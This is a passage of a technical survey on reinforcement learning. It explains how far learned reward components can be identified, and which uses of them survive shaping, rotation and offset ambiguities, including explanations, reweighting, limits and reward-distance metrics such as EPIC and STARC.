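To turn these quantities into reward functions, Drago and colleagues assume that every component is a weighted sum of d known features. Let x be the difference between two trajectories' summed features. They need two conditions on the pairs that the judge sees:

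1. The matrices xxᵀ must span all symmetric d × d matrices. This takes at least d(d + 1)/2 different values of x, because D² is a quadratic function of x with that many coefficients.
2. For some x, the pairs must also include tx, where t is neither 1 nor −1. The spread is then |t| times as large while β stays the same, which separates the two.

The first condition is hard to meet. With one feature for each transition, the two-route example would need at least 10 different values of x, but comparing the two routes supplies only one value and its reverse. The condition also rules out potential shaping, because a shaping change that the features could express would not affect any comparison.

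Under these conditions, the sum of the components is identifiable (Theorem 3.5). The differences between the components and their average are identifiable only up to a common scale c and an orthogonal transformation (a rotation or reflection) that leaves the sum unchanged.

The answers don't determine the scale, because doubling every difference from the average and halving κ leaves them unchanged. In the two-route example, scaling the differences in the designer's components by c = 2 changes B's advantage from (0, 1) to (−0.5, 1.5), while c = 0.5 changes it to (0.25, 0.75). As c approaches zero, the components approach the equal split. Drago and colleagues recommend fixing κ at or above the judge's true value, which keeps c at 1 or below. The learned components then show too little conflict rather than too much.

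With two components, the only other freedom is to swap their names. With three, the differences from the average lie in a plane, and any rotation of that plane preserves the spread. Consider two pairs of trajectories with advantages of

(3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1).

Both sum to 3. Their differences from the average are (2, −1, −1) and (1, 1, −2), and the squares add up to 6 in each case. The judge is therefore as likely to give any particular answer for one pair as for the other, whatever the values of κ, α and β. Yet in the first pair one trajectory is at least as good as the other on every component, while in the second each trajectory is better on at least one component.

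One of the possible rotations changes the first advantages into the second. It replaces the components with

R_1′ = (2R_1 − R_2 + 2R_3)/3

R_2′ = (2R_1 + 2R_2 − R_3)/3

R_3′ = (−R_1 + 2R_2 + 2R_3)/3.

The new components have the same sum as the old ones and fit every comparison equally well, but each new component mixes all three old ones. With k components, the rotations leave (k − 1)(k − 2)/2 numbers free, which is 1 for three components and 36 for ten. Drago and colleagues conjecture that any model with only these four answers has a limit on how many components it can usefully identify.

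Finding a good fit is a separate difficulty. They prove that with two or more components, no model that meets their basic requirements has a convex training loss, so training can stop at a suboptimal solution. Their error bound for such solutions includes a term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two components, they give a procedure that finds the best solution.

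### Which trade-offs remain valid

Someone might look for good trade-offs by choosing weights on the learned components and computing the policy with the highest weighted return. The learned components may be scaled and rotated versions of the true ones, in which case weights w on them are equivalent to different weights on the true components. Theorem 3.7 describes when the resulting policy is still sensible.

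Equal weights are always safe because they depend only on the sum. With two components, every policy that is best for some weights on the learned components is also best for some weights on the true ones. If c is below 1, however, the search may miss some policies that are best for other true weights. With c = 0.5, for instance, the learned weights correspond only to true task weights from 0.25 to 0.75, so the search could miss the best policy for someone who cares almost entirely about the task.

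With three components, the policy is Pareto optimal if the weights are less than 1/√6 (about 0.41) from equal weights in Euclidean distance. Beyond that distance, some of the true weights may be negative. In the rotation above, a user who puts all the weight on R_1′ is maximising (2R_1 − R_2 + 2R_3)/3, which rewards the agent for doing badly on R_2. Let B be the largest range of expected returns that policies can produce in any one component. If c = 1, the theorem guarantees that no other policy can beat the chosen one by more than B/4 on all three components at once. Drago and colleagues show that this bound can't be improved in general.

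They illustrate the theory in a 5 by 5 grid. One component rewards the agent for being in the bottom-right corner, a second favours the top row, and a third penalises squares next to two obstacles. In each of ten runs, a simulated judge that followed the model exactly compared 5,000 pairs of 20-step trajectories, and the program was given the true κ. With only the first two components and no obstacles, the program recovered the corner reward almost exactly and the correct row-by-row pattern for the second component, apart from a constant in each. Such constants are expected when trajectories have equal length.

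With all three components, part of the obstacle penalty appeared in the other two, and the top-row component gained a reward for reaching the corner. The published maps average the ten runs after matching each learned component to the most similar true one. If the runs ended at different rotations, errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, so the leakage in a single run could be larger than it appears in the maps. Since κ was known, the rotation had only one free angle, and a few component labels could have determined it.

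## Which uses of learned components survive the ambiguity?

People usually want reward components for uses such as choosing or explaining an action. By Skalse and colleagues' test, a use survives the ambiguity of a data source if every reward function that fits the data gives the same answer. For a list of components, the result depends on whether the ambiguity consists of constant offsets, per-component shaping or arbitrary changes that cancel in the sum.

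### Acting on the total

An agent that maximises the total reward doesn't need the components. Offsetting changes to the components leave the total on every transition unchanged, so they can't affect the agent's choices. An observer who has only returns may learn a shaped version of the total, but the same policies remain optimal.

Skalse and colleagues find that most common data sources, including returns and noisy comparisons, are good enough for this purpose in a fixed environment. Comparisons by a judge who never errs may not be enough. If such a judge ranks three outcomes as bad, fair and good, the ranking doesn't show how far apart they are. An agent needs to know that to choose between a guaranteed fair outcome and a coin toss between the other two.

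### Explaining a choice between actions

Juozapaitis and colleagues explain why an agent chose action a_1 over a_2 in state s by listing the difference in each component's Q-value:

Δ_i = Q_i(s, a_1) − Q_i(s, a_2).

They call the list a reward difference explanation. In the two-route example, the differences between going to B and going to C are 0 for the task and 1 for energy.

These explanations survive per-component shaping. As the potentials cancel along a trajectory, every Q-value in state s falls by the same amount:

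Q_i′(s, a) = Q_i(s, a) − Φ_i(s).

Φ_i(s) cancels when we subtract the Q-values of two actions in the same state, but not when we compare two different states.

Arbitrary offsetting changes to the components can reverse an explanation. Moving 3 from task to energy on A→C changes the task reward there from 0 to −3 and the energy reward from −2 to 1, leaving the total at −2. The energy return is now 1 through C and −1 through B, so C looks better on energy. B's advantage is now 3 for the task and −2 for energy. Moving any amount above 1 would reverse the energy comparison.

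With many components, a full list of differences can be hard to read, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also define a minimal sufficient explanation. Suppose the differences are 5, 3, 1, −6 and −1. The disadvantages add up to 7, and the smallest set of advantages that outweighs them is 5 and 3. The explanation also includes the −6, which outweighs the 5 alone and so shows why the 3 is needed. It leaves out the 1 and the −1. Since the calculation uses only differences, shaping doesn't change this shorter explanation either. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites six works that combine reward decomposition with other explanation methods.

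Juozapaitis and colleagues applied both kinds of explanation to Lunar Lander, using reward components from the simulator. Near the landing pad, the agent's decisions depended mainly on the velocity and distance terms, which the designers had added to guide learning, and hardly at all on the crash penalty. A component that consisted only of potential shaping, with the agent's own discount, would have the same Q-value for every action in a state, so it could never explain a choice. If the learned Q-values were accurate, the velocity and distance terms were therefore not pure potential shaping and could have changed which policy was best.

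### Constants and episode length

In an endless discounted task, adding a constant c to one component on every step raises that component's return by c/(1 − γ), whatever the agent does, so the constant cancels from every difference in return between actions. Adding the constant is a special case of shaping, with Φ_i = −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

This argument fails when episodes end, because the potential must be zero at a terminal state. With n steps left, the constant adds

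c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.99, a constant c in each step's reward adds 39.5c to the discounted return with 50 steps left and 63.4c with 100. Even c = 0.1 would therefore give an action that leads to the longer episode an advantage of about 2.4.

### Diagnosing agents whose components are known

Component values can also help engineers find out why an agent learns badly. MacGlashan and colleagues built an agent for this purpose, SAC-D, from the standard soft actor-critic algorithm. SAC-D learns a Q-value for each known reward component and uses their sum to improve its policy.

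Soft actor-critic trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid excessive optimism. A simple version with separate estimates for each reward component learned less well than the original. Taking the lower estimate for each component made the total too pessimistic, so the researchers took all the components from whichever network had the lower total. They also added a method that stops one component's errors from dominating the training. The final version did slightly better than the original over eight simulated tasks, but on a Bipedal Walker course with obstacles it completed 26 training steps per second, compared with 174 for the original.

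To measure how much a component affects the agent's decisions, they defined its influence as

λ‖∇_a Q(s, a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s, a)‖,

where Q_¬i is the total Q-value without component i, ∇_a is the gradient with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. The two Q-values differ by w_iQ_i, so the influence equals λ‖w_i∇_aQ_i(s, a)‖. A component with a large value has little influence if that value is nearly the same for every action. Influence survives shaping, because the gradient of Φ_i(s) with respect to the action is zero.

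In Lunar Lander, MacGlashan and colleagues compared each component's predicted return with the return the agent received. The predictions for the landing bonus were wrong near the end of the episode. The simulator gives the bonus many steps after touchdown, and the agent's observations stay constant until then, so the predictions couldn't reflect how close the bonus was. After the researchers added an input that counts the steps since the lander stopped moving, the typical prediction error over the last 25 steps of successful landings fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predictions and returns rose from 0.52 to 0.996.

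This check would also work for a component known only up to shaping, since the prediction and the return from state s would both fall by Φ_i(s). Checking signs would not work for such a component, because a positive prediction for a penalty might reflect only a negative potential. Without that ambiguity, a positive prediction for a penalty must be an error. MacGlashan and colleagues noticed this error in some predictions for the crash penalty. Constraining the predictions to be negative made them easier to interpret but didn't improve the policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues found the same kind of error in another agent and traced it to the Adam optimiser, whose small early mistakes grew as the agent learned from its own predictions.

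MacGlashan and colleagues also changed a weight during training. On the Bipedal Walker course with obstacles, the penalty for falling had the most influence early on, and agents tended to stand still. When the researchers started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1, agents made more forward progress over the first 200,000 training steps, averaged over ten runs.

### Changing the weights of learned components

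Reweighting survives per-component shaping. If the new weights are w_1, …, w_k, the reweighted total of the shaped components is

w_1R_1 + … + w_kR_k + γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s), where Ψ = w_1Φ_1 + … + w_kΦ_k.

This is the correct new total with the potential Ψ, so the optimal policies are correct for any weights, even negative ones.

Arbitrary offsetting changes can make reweighting counterproductive. Suppose someone doubles the energy weight in the two-route example to save energy. With the designer's components, the return is 2 − 2 = 0 through B and 2 − 4 = −2 through C, so the agent still chooses B. If the learned components have 3 moved from task to energy on A→C, the return through C appears to be −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent switches to C and uses twice as much energy.

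Constant offsets cancel in the original total but not in the reweighted one. Suppose the agent can also give up by going straight from A to T, for a task reward of 0 and an energy reward of −0.5. With the energy weight doubled, giving up returns −1, which is worse than the 0 through B. Adding 3 to the task reward and subtracting 3 from the energy reward on every step reduces the reward for each step by 3 under the new weights. The return is then −4.5 through B and −4 for giving up, so the agent gives up.

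If three components are known only up to scaling and rotation, the trade-off guarantees of Drago and colleagues cover only nearly equal weights.

*Strategy Masking* (2025) multiplies each component's Q-value by an adjustable weight, so that a user can change an agent's behaviour without retraining it. Shaping doesn't change which action has the highest reweighted Q-value, because the potentials shift every action's value equally. If the Q-values are exact, a standard result guarantees that choosing this action is at least as good under the new weights as keeping the old policy.

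It may still fall short of the best policy because, as MacGlashan and colleagues warn, the Q-values are based on the agent following its old policy after the next action. For example, a longer road might save energy only if the robot also drives more slowly on it, but the old Q-values are based on the old speed.

### Setting a limit on one component

A component can be used to set a limit on its return. For example, requiring an energy return of at least −1.5 allows the route through B and excludes the route through C. Shaping lowers a policy's average component return by the average of Φ_i over the starting states, which is the same for every policy. With a zero-initial potential, this average is zero, so the limit still allows the same policies.

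If the observer has only comparisons of complete trajectories, the potential at A is unknown. If Φ_2(A) = 1, the energy returns would appear to be −2 and −3, so neither route would appear to meet the limit. Measuring the energy used in one episode would be enough to find the shift and correct both values. A relative limit, such as using no more energy than the route through B, needs no correction.

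A constant offset that subtracts 3 from energy on every step lowers both energy returns by 4.5, so again neither route meets the limit. The relative limit works here because the routes are equally long. Both kinds of limit can fail under arbitrary offsetting changes. After the transfer on A→C, for example, the energy return through C appears to be 1, and the agent could take the route that the limit should exclude.

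Limits on single steps are less robust. A limit that rules out energy rewards below −1.5 allows the step A→B under the designer's components, where its energy reward is −1. Shaping with Φ_2(B) = −2 changes that reward to −2, so the limit would exclude the step even though no energy return has changed.

### Reading a component on one step

Every kind of ambiguity can change a component's value on a single step. Shaping also changes the differences between steps, while a constant offset preserves them.

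This matters for explanations that include timing, such as those in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*. With the designer's components, B's whole energy advantage over C comes from the first step. After shaping with Φ_2(B) = −2, the advantage is still 1 but appears to come from the last step.

### Moving to a new environment

Per-component shaping remains harmless if the transition probabilities change, because the potentials cancel along every trajectory, regardless of its probability. The discount and terminal states must stay the same, and limits may need correcting if episodes start in a different state.

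Changes to the reward that average to zero over the next state are more dangerous, and they can't be detected from Q-values or policies. Suppose an action leads to B or C with equal probability and its true reward is zero, but the learned reward is 50 for landing in B and −50 for landing in C. If the action leads to B 60% of the time in a new environment, the learned reward averages 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 50 = 10 instead of zero.

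Theorem 4.2 of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example. For any true reward function, any old and new transition probabilities, and any function L(s, a), there is a reward function that matches the true one's expected reward for every state and action in the old environment but has expected reward L(s, a) in the new environment wherever the transition probabilities differ.

The proof treats each state and action separately. Let p and q list the old and new probabilities of each next state, and let r list the rewards for reaching them. The rewards must satisfy

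p · r = the true expected reward in the old environment

q · r = L(s, a).

Since p and q are different and each adds up to 1, neither is a multiple of the other, so a solution always exists.

The theorem concerns rewards of the form R(s, a, s′). A reward that depends only on the state, or on the state and action, can't vary with the next state, so this ambiguity disappears. The theorem also requires data, such as Q-values or policies, that reveal only averages over next states.

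If the step totals are also known, the total stays correct in the new environment, but the components may not. The energy component could gain 50 on landing in B and lose 50 on landing in C while the task component does the opposite. The agent would still act correctly, but its explanations could be badly wrong. A known limit on the size of the component rewards would help. If they must lie between −1 and 1, moving from 50% to 60% can change a component's expected reward by at most 0.2.

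Skalse and Abate later proved that if the transition probabilities differ in even one state, two rewards that fit the same old data can be as far apart in the new environment as the distance measure allows. The measure ignores a reward's overall size, so a large enough change that preserves the fit to the old data can outweigh the rest of the reward.

They proved a similar result for shaping when the discount changes, except when the agent's actions never affect where it goes. In the two-route example, potentials of −5 for the task and 5 for energy at B leave all component returns unchanged at γ = 0.5. At γ = 0.9, the energy return through B becomes 1.5 − 0.9 × 5 = −3 instead of −1. The energy return through C is −2, so C now looks better on energy, although the totals are still correct. This problem can arise even when rewards don't vary with the next state.

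### Comparing learned components with a reference

Researchers sometimes have the true components, for example from a simulator, and want to know how close the learned ones are. Simply subtracting one from the other would count harmless shaping as an error. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a distance called EPIC that avoids this. It first replaces each reward with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

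where the states S and S′ and the action A are independent random draws, with S and S′ from the same distribution. If we add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R, the changes in the four terms cancel. EPIC then calculates the correlation ρ between the two results and reports √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1.

The random draws include impossible transitions, for which a learned reward may be arbitrary. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) reduces this problem with DARD, a distance that draws next states from the environment's transition probabilities.

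Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also remove changes that average out over the next state. One of their methods picks a policy π and replaces the reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) + γV^π(S′)] − V^π(s),

where V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under π. This is the action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average choice. The table applies the method to three versions of the energy component, with a policy that picks B or C at random. Each cell gives the reward before and after.

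| Transition | Designer's energy | Shaped, Φ_2(B) = −2 | After moving 3 on A→C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A→B | −1 → 0.5 | −2 → 0.5 | −1 → −1 |
| A→C | −2 → −0.5 | −2 → −0.5 | 1 → 1 |
| B→T | 0 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| C→T | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |

The shaped version becomes identical to the designer's, but the transfer leaves a component with the opposite signs. STARC then divides each result by its size and measures the distance between them.

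A STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. It also gives upper and lower bounds on how much return an agent could lose by relying on the wrong reward. In tests on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, its correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC and 0.782 for DARD.

Estimates from samples are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and its shaped version was about 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimate for the reward with its sign reversed was 1.71. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues attribute the inflated values to noise, which always increases the estimate. The estimated distances still ranked the test rewards in the expected order.

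Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, object that computing STARC's value functions can take nearly as much work as computing a new policy. Their alternative, SRRD, averages over observed transitions, as EPIC and DARD do, but adds terms that make it less sensitive to missing data. They showed how missing transitions affect EPIC using shaped versions of a constant reward in an eight-state example. EPIC's first step should turn them all into the same number, and it did when every transition was observed. The results had a standard deviation of 2.84 with about 33% of transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing. SRRD's results varied less. SRRD removes shaping but not changes that average out over the next state, so STARC is the better choice when there is enough compute for its value functions.

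The right distance also depends on the use. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) defines separate distances for planning and for comparing policies. Its planning distance is zero whenever two rewards have the same optimal policies.

These distances all treat a reward and its double as equivalent, which is reasonable for a total but not for a component, because doubling the energy component changes its weight relative to the task. Dividing all the components by the same number, instead of each by its own size, keeps their relative scale. EPIC, DARD and SRRD also ignore any constant added to the reward, so the level needs a separate check if episodes vary in length.

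### The uses compared

The table assumes that the observer knows the step totals, so all changes to the components cancel in the original total.

| Use | Constant offsets | Per-component shaping | Arbitrary offsetting changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on the total | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Explaining a choice between actions | Safe if the choice doesn't affect episode length | Safe | Unsafe |
| Changing component weights | Safe if the policy doesn't affect episode length | Safe | Unsafe |
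| Limiting one component's return | Unsafe, but a relative limit is safe if episode length is fixed | Safe if the potential is zero at the start | Unsafe |
| Reading a component on one step | Unsafe, but differences between steps are safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Explaining or reweighting in a new environment | Safe if episode length there is fixed or endless | Safe if the discount and terminal states stay the same | Unsafe |
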